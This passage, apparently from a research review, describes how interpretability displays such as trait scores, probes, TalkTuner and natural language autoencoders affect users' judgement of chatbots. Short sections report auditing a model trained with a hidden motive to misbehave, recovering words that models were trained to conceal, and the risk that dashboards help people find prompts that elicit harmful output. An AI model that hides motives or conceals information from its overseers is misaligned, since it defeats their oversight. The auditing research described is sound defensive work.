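The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.8 becomes about 0.84. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the user separates right answers from wrong ones. The criterion (c) measures how reluctant the user is to accept an answer. In the example, d′ goes from 0.25 to 0.32, a difference far too small to support a conclusion with 20 answers, while c falls from −0.13 to −0.68. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 would make z infinite, so researchers often add half a count to the numerator and one to the denominator. For 10 hits out of 10, this gives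 10.5 ÷ 11, or about 0.95.

Readers have to check what each study calls a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the word for accepting correct advice, as this report does, but *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* uses it for catching an error. Switching between the two definitions leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c.

Whether accepting answers more readily is harmful depends on how often the chatbot is right and how serious each kind of error is. If 95 of 100 answers were right and the user accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the original example, the user would judge about 60 answers correctly without the display and about 78 with it. A user who accepted everything would judge 95 correctly. If accepting a wrong answer is three times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the display raises the total harm in the original example from 19 units to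 23.

Over-reliance means accepting an output when it is wrong, so the false-alarm rate measures it directly. In the example, that rate rises from 5 in 10 wrong answers to 7 in 10. But someone may accept a wrong answer because they had already made the same mistake. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts over-reliance only when people first decide correctly and then switch to the AI's wrong advice. If the user in the example had already reached 3 of the 7 wrong answers on their own, only the other 4 would count. To separate these cases, researchers have to ask for people's own answers first, which can change how people behave, as the apartment experiments suggest.

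### Confidence in one's own judgement

A display may also change how sure people are of their own judgements. To measure this, researchers can ask for a probability with each judgement and calculate the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the user's stated probability that judgement i is correct, and oᵢ is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A user who gets 11 of 20 judgements right and is 90 per cent sure of each scores 0.37, while a user who makes the same judgements but is 55 per cent sure of each scores about 0.25.

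The second user is perfectly calibrated, since 55 per cent of the judgements are right, but can't say which ones to double-check. Someone who was confident about the correct judgements and doubtful about the rest would get an even lower Brier score. The Brier score therefore reflects both calibration and the ability to tell good judgements from bad ones, whereas expected calibration error, which compares stated confidence with accuracy in groups of answers, measures only calibration.

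Confidence should be measured separately from accuracy, as Hong and Roth's results show. When participants saw the explanations, their average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose by two percentage points. Confidence clearly grew much more than accuracy, although these numbers don't yield a Brier score because ratings on that scale aren't probabilities. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as a case where a persuasive detail turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

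### Prediction tests and real decisions

Most people use an AI system to get something done, and they may ignore a display that a prediction test would make them study. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared prediction tests with tasks that people completed with an AI's help. They showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above a certain level. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time, and its judgements came with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

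In the first experiment, 183 people did a proxy task, a stand-in for real use, in which they predicted the AI's decision. They were right 64 per cent of the time whether the explanations used photographs or lists of ingredients, but they trusted the AI more with photographs, and 62 per cent said they preferred that version. In the second experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves, most of them with the AI's advice and explanations. They trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and 63 per cent preferred that version. Yet when the AI was wrong, people reached the right answer 63 per cent of the time with photographs and only 48 per cent with ingredients.

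Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the ingredient lists took more mental effort, which people could avoid in the second experiment by just following the advice. In a small follow-up that fits this account, eleven people did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the photographs, as people had in the prediction test. Talking through each decision may have made them pay more attention to the explanations, so thinking aloud, a common method of studying mental models, can also change how people use a system.

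Prediction tests are still useful when prediction is the user's real task. For example, a programmer deciding whether to run a coding agent on a folder needs to know which files it will read. But for users who have to judge the AI's answers, only a test in which they actually judge answers, including some wrong ones, can show whether the display helps.

### Explanations with no content

A display can also affect people just by being there. In an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to jump the queue at a library copier. For a small job, 60 per cent of people agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94 per cent when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93 per cent when the researcher gave an empty reason, "because I have to make copies".

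Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tried the same idea with a diet app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten got no explanations, and ten got real ones, which described how the app calculated calories and how certain it was. The other ten got placebic explanations, which sound like reasons but add no information, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

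Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who got empty explanations and all ten who got real ones. Eight people with empty explanations felt that they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six with real ones. Four people in each of these two groups chose the salad the app recommended for lunch, but nobody without explanations did. These results are only suggestive, because each group had just ten people, all with a background in computing. But they illustrate why comparing a display only with no display can't establish whether its content made the difference. Eiband and colleagues recommend adding a placebic (empty) explanation as a second baseline.

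Shymanski and colleagues used such a baseline in a larger study. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for various imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. During practice, one group got useful explanations, for instance that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. A placebo group learned only, for example, that claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits for this person, and a third group got no explanations. In a later test without explanations, the first group missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, the placebo group by 3.05 and the third group by 2.87. The two groups that had received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent. A study of hidden state could use the same three groups, but would need to test knowledge of the system instead of pensions.

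Empty explanations don't always increase trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), neither faithful nor random explanations raised people's trust ratings, and with the most accurate classifier, adding an explanation lowered them. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019) that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A placebo therefore has to look sensible. In a panel beside a chat window, a line such as "The model has updated its internal state" would be a better placebo than random numbers, which could mislead people.

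Expectations can influence performance as well as trust, so objective tests need placebo controls too. *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, an article from the Finnish research centre FCAI, describes such a placebo effect. The researcher Welsch concludes that many studies may have been skewed in favour of AI systems.

### Two threats to validity

A study with a sensible measure and a placebo can still reach the wrong conclusion if its reference value is the number on the display. Suppose the display shows a flattery score of 70, and the researchers treat 70 as the correct answer. A user who copies the display gets an error of zero. If independent readers of the conversation would put the flattery at 40, a user who ignored the display and answered 45 was close to their judgement but gets an error of 25. The results would favour the display even if its score had nothing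 to do with flattery.

A user who copies a display's score can learn from it, as a person learns the temperature from a thermometer, but someone must have checked the display against an independent reference. For a trait display, that reference could be ratings from people who read the conversation without seeing the score. Researchers could also remove the panel and ask users to rate a new conversation, which would show whether they had learned to recognise the trait themselves. Hase and Bansal guarded against a similar problem by keeping the explained examples out of their forward test.

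The other threat arises when the groups differ in more than the display. A panel can also make people spend longer on each reply, or reveal what the researchers are interested in. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), for example, one version of a trait display combined a chart that changed after every turn with a separate panel, a message in the chat and pulsing outlines. If people do better with that version, any of its parts could be the reason. An attention cue alone can have a large effect, as the message about odd apartments did.

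Researchers can separate the effects by giving one group the cues without the numbers and another the numbers without the cues. Hase and Bansal's students and Hong and Roth's participants made predictions first without explanations and then with them, so practice may account for part of any gain. Researchers could measure the effect of practice by adding a group that makes predictions without explanations both times. Readers can check for such differences only if they know exactly what each group saw and did, and Mueller and colleagues urge researchers to report their instructions, procedures and control conditions as fully as experimental psychologists do.

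## Reading a language model's internal state for display

A flattery score of 70 is calculated from thousands of activations, and it depends partly on which examples researchers choose to learn from and what they count as 100 per cent. The displays built so far for ordinary users rely on two methods. Probes sort activations into categories, such as age groups, and trait vectors measure how far activations lean towards a trait.

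### Probes

A probe learns from labelled examples. Chen and colleagues wanted TalkTuner to show a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, but they had no suitable real conversations labelled with these attributes, so they had two language models, GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat, write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users who each had a given attribute. To check the results, they had GPT-4 guess the attribute from each conversation. Its guesses matched the label for 88 per cent of the age conversations, 93 per cent for gender and 95 per cent for socioeconomic status. It could not identify education unless the user had stated it.

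The researchers ran each conversation through LLaMa2Chat-13B with an unfinished sentence at the end, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at the last token. This gave them one activation vector, x, at each layer. Their probe is a logistic classifier, which multiplies every entry by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

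p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

Here θ is the list of weights and θ·x is the total. A total of 0 gives a p of 50 per cent, and a total of about 1.4 gives 80 per cent. Training adjusts the weights until p is high for conversations with the label and low for the others.

Each category has its own probe, so one user's scores for child, adolescent, adult and older adult need not add up to 100 per cent. Chen and colleagues trained a set of probes on each layer and held back a fifth of the conversations for testing. The best probes classified 94 to 98 per cent of the test conversations correctly. Accuracy generally rose in later layers, which suggests that the probes were not just detecting the words of the conversation. By default, TalkTuner displays the top category for each attribute with a percentage beside it.

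These accuracy figures apply to invented users. The model was instructed to make each gender conversation reflect the user's gender, which probably made the invented men and women more stereotypical than real ones. A probe that is 94 per cent accurate on such conversations may do worse with a man who talks about clothing design. The method also limits which categories a panel can offer. Chen and colleagues dropped a non-binary category because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

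### Trait vectors

Flattery is a matter of degree, so a score suits it better than a category. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built scores for eight traits in a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They made a vector for each trait in five steps:

1. Another model, Claude Haiku 3.5, wrote five pairs of opposing system prompts. For empathy, one prompt asked for deep understanding and its partner asked for detachment.
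2. Claude also wrote 40 questions likely to bring out the trait, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job. Llama answered every question under each of the ten prompts, which gave 400 replies.
3. GPT-4.1-mini rated how strongly each reply showed the trait, and the researchers discarded replies that did not fit their prompt.
4. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each remaining reply, then averaged the results separately for the two kinds of prompt.
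5. They subtracted one average from the other. The difference is the trait vector.

Both sides answered the same questions, so the subtraction removes much of the topics' effect. To score a new chatbot, the researchers take the activations at the last token of its system prompt and measure how far they extend along the trait vector. The chatbot doesn't have to write anything, so its designer can see the scores before the first conversation. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, by the same three researchers, uses a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and six traits. It takes the activations at the last token of the user's latest message instead, so the score can change with every turn.

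### Putting several traits on one chart

The two projects give different formulas for the score:

2025: s = (a · v) / ‖v‖

2026: s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

In both, a is the current activation vector and v is the trait vector. The dot product a · v is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Suppose activations had only two entries, with a = (3, 1), v = (2, 0) for flattery, and a second trait vector w = (0, 4) for toxicity.

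| | Flattery, v = (2, 0) | Toxicity, w = (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of products | 3×2 + 1×0 = 6 | 3×0 + 1×4 = 4 |
| Length of trait vector | 2 | 4 |
| Score, dividing by length | 6 ÷ 2 = 3 | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 |
| Score, dividing by squared length | 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 | 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25 |

The first formula gives the distance that a reaches in the trait's direction, whatever the length of the trait vector. The second gives the same distance as a multiple of the trait vector, so 1.5 means one and a half times the gap between the average flattering reply and the average reply of the opposite kind. On a bar chart, the flattery bar would be three times as long as the toxicity bar under the first formula and six times as long under the second, although the chatbot's state is identical. (After giving the first formula, Karny and colleagues say that they normalised the score by the vector's length. If they meant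 a second division, they were using the 2026 formula all along.)

Neither formula gives scores that are comparable across traits, so both projects rescale the scores before showing them. For each trait, the researchers generated some system prompts meant to express it as strongly as possible and others meant to express its opposite. They used the most extreme scores as the ends of the scale. In 2026 they took these extremes from whole simulated conversations, with the messages shuffled so that no message always came at the same point.

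If the most flattering prompt scored 6 and the most toxic one scored 2 under the first formula, the current scores of 3 and 1 would both become 50 per cent. Under the second formula, the extremes would be 3 and 0.5, and the current scores of 1.5 and 0.25 would also become 50 per cent. Rescaling cancels the difference between the formulas, and the two bars end up the same length.

The extremes therefore matter more to users than the formula does. A reading of 50 per cent for toxicity means halfway to the most toxic state the researchers managed to produce. If the model resists instructions to be toxic, that state may be fairly mild, and a little rudeness could produce a high reading. Prompt wording also affects scores. Karny and colleagues found that shorter prompts gave scores further from zero than longer ones with equivalent content, and that scores were reliable only when prompts used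 complete, properly punctuated sentences.

### Checking scores against requested levels

To validate the scores, the researchers had Claude write five system prompts in 2025 expressing a trait at each level from 1 to 5. They then fitted a straight line to the scores against the requested levels and calculated R², the share of the variation in the scores that the line accounts for. They repeated this for each layer and kept the one with the best fit across traits, which was layer 20 in the smaller model and layer 11 in the larger one.

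The 2025 fit was weakest for hallucination, the tendency to make things up, with an R² of 0.34. Flattery and encouragement had values of 0.56 to 0.57, and the other five traits ranged from 0.73 to 0.90. In 2026, with ten levels, ten prompts per level and 20 test questions per prompt, R² was at least 0.90 for all six traits. The fit for flattery clearly improved, but the higher minimum also partly reflects a different choice of traits, since the 2026 list left out hallucination. Both sets of figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the layer and to measure the fit.

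The prompts may not have matched the requested level of the trait. In 2026, three people read 60 of the 600 prompts and rated the trait's level in each from 1 to 10. Their ratings differed from the requested level by 0.99 points on average.

However, these people rated the instructions, not the chatbot's replies. The regression shows that the flattery score rises when the system prompt asks for more flattery. It doesn't show whether the replies become equally flattering, or whether the score would detect flattery that developed over a long conversation without such an instruction. The traits were also tested one at a time, so the results don't show whether the flattery score rises when a chatbot is merely warm.

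The researchers also checked whether users' messages could change the scores during a conversation. With an ordinary assistant, simulated messages designed to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by an average of 0.66, but those designed to bring out flattery raised the flattery score by only 0.06. Either those messages did little to make the model flatter the user, or the model did flatter the user and the score barely reflected it. Independent ratings of the replies could show which happened. This matters because the trials of these displays used the scores as the reference for users' ratings.

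### Traits that do not lie along a line

A trait vector can work only if the trait corresponds roughly to one direction in activation space. Suppose replies with invented facts have activations at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), perhaps because inventing a date and inventing a quotation involve different activity in the model. Suppose also that truthful replies have activations at (0, 2) and (0, −2). Both groups average (0, 0), so subtracting one average from the other gives zero and there is no trait vector, even though a curved boundary would separate the groups perfectly.

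The weak fit for hallucination doesn't prove that this happened. Karny and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't hallucinate predictably on request, which would leave them with poor examples, and that refusals may have reduced the number of usable replies for safety-related traits. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that some features of language models do not appear to be linear, and that even vectors that steer a model's behaviour often work inconsistently on inputs unlike the ones they came from. A low R² is at least a warning, but there is no such warning when a trait vector fits the test prompts well and fails on real conversations.

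### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe can detect an attribute that has no effect on the reply. To test for an effect, Chen and colleagues added a multiple of a probe's weight vector to the activations at layers 20 to 29 while the model answered 30 questions for each attribute. One question was how to style one's hair for a formal event. They then gave GPT-4 pairs of replies, such as one produced with the user set to "older adult" and one with "adolescent", and asked it to identify which was which.

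With the probes that read the attributes most accurately, GPT-4 succeeded on 80 to 93 per cent of the questions, depending on the attribute. The researchers had trained a second set of probes on the last token of the user's message, without the added sentence about the user. These were slightly less accurate at reading attributes but better at changing replies, with success rates of 93 to 100 per cent. Some effects were hard to foresee. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but with the user set to low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

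The direction that best predicts an attribute therefore may not be the one that most affects the answer. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the second set of probes learned from activations the model was using for many different tasks. A very accurate reading on a display may thus be a poor guide to how much the attribute affects the answer. The experiment also shows only that a strong push can change replies, not how much the model's ordinary guess about a user contributed to any particular reply.

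### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and trait vectors find only what researchers decide to look for. If a model's guess about a user's religion affected its advice, TalkTuner's four attributes would not include it. Sparse autoencoders search for recurring patterns without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list:

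â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction in activation space, each f is the amount of that direction in the current activation, and â is the rebuilt vector. Training penalises both the distance between a and â and the use of many directions at once. Suppose the available directions include (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1). The network could rebuild the activation (3, 1) from three of the first plus one of the second, or from one of the third. The second penalty favours using the third direction alone. Researchers hope this breaks a mixed activation into a few parts, called features, that each mean something to a person.

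The features have no labels at first. To label one, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and identifies what they have in common. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Huang and colleagues warn, however, that the features may not match human concepts, and that one concept can split into several features as the number of features grows. A bar based on a single "flattery" feature could stay low while the chatbot praises the user in a way that activates a different feature.

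### Turning activations into sentences

Other researchers have trained language models to describe activations in words. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned a model to answer questions about another model's activations, much as developers train image models on questions about pictures. To get activations for which the answers were known, they gave the target model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, recorded its activations during a conversation, and paired them with questions and answers about how the assistant behaves. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, a commercial language model wrote both the instructions and the question-answer pairs. The survey lists one limitation of this method, which is that what the fine-tuned model learns from such examples may not carry over to other activations.

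Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to widen the range with more varied training. They added yes-or-no questions about texts, for example whether a review was positive, and exercises in which the model had to predict the words just before or after the ones whose activations it received. The full set had about a million examples. To pass an activation to the oracle, they put a placeholder in its prompt and, after an early layer, added the activation to the oracle's own activation h at that position:

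h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here v is the activation to be explained. The formula scales v to the length of h, so that activations of different sizes have a comparable strength.

Researchers tested whether the oracles could uncover information that models had learned in training. In one test, the models had been trained to give hints about a word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that read the models' internals. In another, the target model had learned facts about fictional people, and the oracle was given activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. It correctly answered questions such as the person's favourite food about 14 per cent of the time for open models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. These scores are low for a display, but the oracle could not have found the answers by reconstructing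 the prompt, because they weren't in it.

Karvonen and colleagues say that the oracles often guess wrong and usually answer rather than express uncertainty, which they were not trained to do. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, so a negative answer can also mislead. If an oracle said that the chatbot had not guessed a user's race, the activation could still contain that guess.

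Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did away with the questions. Their method trains two language models together. A verbaliser writes a description of an activation, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the result is to the original, the higher the verbaliser's reward. The researchers report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

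FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average activation)

A value of 0 means the descriptions are no help, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The autoencoders the researchers evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8. This reward does not require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries of text that Claude Opus 4.5 had written.

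Some descriptions do capture information that the model later uses. After Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", the autoencoder's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and reconstructed an activation from each version. They added the difference between the two to the model's own activation, and the model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time.

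The method has also helped auditors. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the method's descriptions and less than 3 per cent of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

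The amount of computation the verbaliser needs is a serious obstacle to using it in a chat display. It generates around 500 tokens to describe each activation, often more than the chatbot's reply, whereas a trait score takes one short calculation.

### Invented descriptions

The descriptions also contain many false details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description got the topic right but gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

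For each of the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, more than 75 per cent of the claims in the descriptions either contradicted the original text or had no support in it. Even so, another language model that saw only the descriptions could correctly answer simple questions about the text, such as its topic or sentiment, 79 to 86 per cent of the time. It could also pick the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

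Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training method allows false descriptions. Good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but a false description can contain that information too. For example, if the verbaliser names a certain king whenever a text concerns Korean history, the reconstructor can learn what the name signals, even if the text never mentions him. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports early evidence from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

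More training doesn't solve the problem by itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, raised accuracy substantially by adding a short final stage in which a language model judged each claim against the text and rewarded true ones. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

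Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes and to give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, because both are more likely to be true. Anyone can reread the conversation to check claims about it. But people would want such a display for its claims about the model's reasoning, such as that the model suspects the user is lying, and there is no text to check those against.

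There may also be limits to what activations can reveal. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 test of several techniques that read activations, including natural language autoencoders. None was better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. For the student who asked about universities, repeating the request without the remark about volunteering may still be the better test.

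### Interfaces for experts and for everyone else

Huang and colleagues reviewed methods like these and arranged the possible interfaces along four dimensions:

| Dimension | What it describes | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | What the user can do | Inspect, steer, edit |
| Target | The part of the model involved | Activations, components, circuits, parameters |
| Referent | What that part represents | A concept, a computation, information about the user, a behaviour |
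| Purpose | What the interface is for | Understanding the mechanism, making sense of a subject, supporting decisions, auditing, control |

They then placed eleven existing interfaces in this scheme and found that only three were for lay users. One is TalkTuner, which lets people inspect and steer information about themselves. The others are the 2025 and 2026 trait displays, which let people inspect the chatbot's behaviour to support their decisions. All three read activations using probes or trait vectors. The other eight include Circuit Tracer, which graphs how features inside a model connect, and three tools for exploring the features of sparse autoencoders. The list is illustrative, not exhaustive, and its compilers include people who built each of the three lay interfaces.

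So far, mainly expert auditors use interfaces that turn activations into sentences. Huang and colleagues see a particular risk in giving these interfaces to the public, because a sentence about what a model "believes" or "wants" may lead users to see intentions in what is only a statistical pattern. They suggest describing the internals in terms of algorithms and computation instead, though nobody yet knows whether that would help.

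## Displays of what a system has inferred about its user

Well before chatbots became common, Facebook used an algorithm to choose which of their friends' posts people saw in their News Feed, based on each person's connections and activity on the site. *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015) describes FeedVis, an application that let 40 Facebook users see what the algorithm had left out.

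The researchers first asked participants whether a public post by an imaginary friend, Sarah, would appear in their feed. Of the 40 participants, 25 (62.5 per cent) didn't know that the feed left anything out. They believed it showed every post, and that they missed some because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

FeedVis showed everything a participant's friends had posted in the past week or less next to the posts that the feed had shown. A second view sorted friends by how many of their posts the feed had shown. Some participants learned that they had been wrong about their friends as well as about Facebook. Seven had assumed that certain friends never posted, and others had thought that a friend was hiding posts from them because they weren't close.

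Participants who knew about Facebook's feed algorithm were more active, visiting the site about 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the others. They had not been members for longer, and the feed did not hide a larger share of their friends' posts. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the algorithm, and Facebook showed them statistics on how many people each post had reached. These are correlations, and people who already suspected a filter may have been more inclined to explore the settings.

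Of the 30 people who answered a follow-up email two to six months later, 83 per cent said they had changed how they used Facebook. Some switched to a chronological feed, and others became careful about what they "liked". Most were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, though one had stopped using Facebook.

FeedVis showed users what the algorithm had removed, but not why, so they still had to guess. *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, another study of 40 Facebook users, showed participants alternative displays of their feeds and recorded ten folk theories about how the feed worked. A user who "liked" more of a friend's posts to keep that friend visible was acting on such a theory, and could not use FeedVis to check it.

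### The user model and the system model

The idea of showing users a chatbot's guesses about them came from a conversation in which Portuguese grammar revealed one. Weaver (2025) reports in *Inside the Black Box* that the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT, in Portuguese, what to wear to a work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and began to address her as a woman. English has no masculine and feminine forms of address like these, so an English speaker could have received the same advice without any sign that ChatGPT had guessed their gender.

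In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) proposed that chatbots should have dashboards, as cars do. During a conversation, the dashboard would show the user model, which is what the system internally represents about the user, such as age or nationality. It would also show the system model, which represents the system's own state or tendencies, such as whether it is writing fiction or fact. They called the argument tentative and untested. It depends on the hypothesis that neural networks contain representations people can interpret, and at the time they had found no specific evidence of either model in any large system.

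Viégas and Wattenberg thought that choosing which readings to display would probably be the most important design decision, and warned that a useful reading can still be unwelcome. A programmer might be reassured or insulted to see a coding assistant's estimate of their skill. Gender matters for some clothing advice, but systems that infer it automatically cause many problems. If researchers could find a sign that the system was judging the user negatively, Viégas and Wattenberg would make it as prominent as a car's low-fuel light.

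An unreliable reading can still be worth showing. A Tesla's screen shows the vehicles the car has detected around it, and the displayed vehicles sometimes jump between lanes at traffic lights. This reminds the driver that the car's detection is imperfect. Similarly, users who saw a chatbot's display waver between "child" and "adult" would know that they should state their age.

Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) argue in *Dashboards for AI*, a later version of the proposal, that a few important readings may be enough, so designers needn't wait until researchers understand the whole network. They also raise the objection that someone trying to make a chatbot say harmful things could use the dashboard to see which prompts were working. They think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, much as a speedometer is worth having even though it tempts some drivers to see how fast the car will go.

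### How TalkTuner works

Chen, Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues built TalkTuner, a dashboard for the first half of the proposal. A panel to the left of an ordinary chat window shows four user attributes that probes read from LLaMa2Chat-13B's activations: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Each attribute starts as "unknown". After each turn, the probes read the activations again, and the panel shows the most likely category for each attribute with a percentage. Users can open a menu to see the other categories.

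When the researchers asked the chatbot for the user's gender instead of using a probe, it declined to guess in 88 per cent of conversations, replying that it could not make assumptions. Yet its intermediate layers could contain the right answer, which the last layers then replaced with a refusal. The probes also worked fairly well on text by real people. Without further training, the gender probe scored 85 per cent on comments by 3,044 Reddit users (weighting men and women equally), compared with 94 per cent on the invented conversations.

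The panel also has controls. Clicking one arrow pins an attribute such as "male" at 100 per cent, and clicking the other pins it at 0. The software then adds a direction to the model's activations, as in the causal tests, and the chatbot rewrites its reply. The user's messages stay the same, so users don't have to type personal details into a conversation that the company might keep.

For these controls, the researchers used the set of probes that had changed replies most reliably. In the causal tests, GPT-4 had matched those replies to the right settings for every question on age and education, 97 per cent of questions on socioeconomic status and 93 per cent on gender, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

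Some changes affected the content of the answers as well as their tone. When an imaginary user in Los Angeles asked about Hawaii, the chatbot correctly said that direct flights were available, but it denied this once the researchers set the user to low socioeconomic status. The harder the researchers pushed the setting toward high status, the more expensive were the cars and New York apartments that the chatbot recommended.

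### What people did with the dashboard

Nineteen people tried TalkTuner, asking for advice on a party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They used a different interface for each task: a plain chat window, one with the panel, and one with the panel and its controls. They thought aloud as they worked and answered interview questions at the end.

After six turns of conversation, the panel's readings of age, gender and education were correct 78 per cent of the time on average. The researchers did not ask participants about their socioeconomic status, so they could not check the panel's reading of it. Eight participants were surprised that the chatbot had a model of them at all, or that the model was so accurate.

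The figure is less impressive because the participants were so alike. All 19 had university degrees, and at least 17 were between 18 and 34. A panel that always displayed "adult, college, female" would have been right at least 82 per cent of the time. The study therefore can't show how well the panel distinguishes between people of different ages or education levels.

Averaged over all turns, including the early ones when the panel had little information, accuracy was 70.4 per cent for men and 58.6 per cent for women. Accuracy improved as the conversation went on for men, but improved little for women. The panel eventually classed three of the six women with longer conversations as men. One had asked for camping ideas, another had mentioned enjoying outdoor activities, and a third had written that she didn't own any dresses. With so few people, the gap could be due to chance, but these mistakes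 follow familiar stereotypes. The invented conversations used to train the probes may have contributed, since they probably contained stereotypes too.

Nearly half the participants found biased replies, mostly by changing the settings to see what other people would get. When one man asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and then lowered the setting for his socioeconomic status, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Another participant got much shorter answers after changing the education or socioeconomic status setting. Three women noticed that replies became more detailed when they set their gender to male.

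Not everyone wanted the chatbot to ignore their gender. For one man who kept getting suggestions for dresses, the problem was that the chatbot had applied the wrong stereotype. He would have been happy with conventional men's clothes.

### Discomfort, privacy and trust

Five participants called it uncomfortable to see the chatbot infer their demographic details. A wrong guess could be worse than a right one. One woman was a little offended at not being understood, and a man said that a chatbot mistaking a man for a woman could reinforce teasing he already got from his friends. Another participant thought that someone with little money might not enjoy having to correct the chatbot by setting their own status to "low".

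Seven people worried about privacy, and some of them thought companies might use the guesses for targeted advertising. Weaver quotes a similar example from the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, in which a car dealer's chatbot works out how much a customer is ready to spend. A panel that shows the customer this guess doesn't create the risk, because the chatbot can make the guess without it. But if the guess stays hidden, only the dealer benefits. One participant in the TalkTuner study reasoned similarly and preferred seeing and adjusting the user model to having it hidden.

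Participants liked the dashboard despite these worries. On a seven-point scale, their wish to see the user model in future averaged 6.11 and to use the controls 6.00. They were also significantly more willing to use the full dashboard again than the plain chat window. Participants filled out questionnaires only after using those two interfaces, so the ratings can't separate the effect of seeing the panel from the effect of controlling it.

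Ten participants linked their trust to the accuracy of the user model, and several trusted the chatbot more when the panel described them correctly, but discovering stereotypes often reduced trust. One woman got better answers after pinning her gender to male, and said it made her sad that the best settings did not match her real profile.

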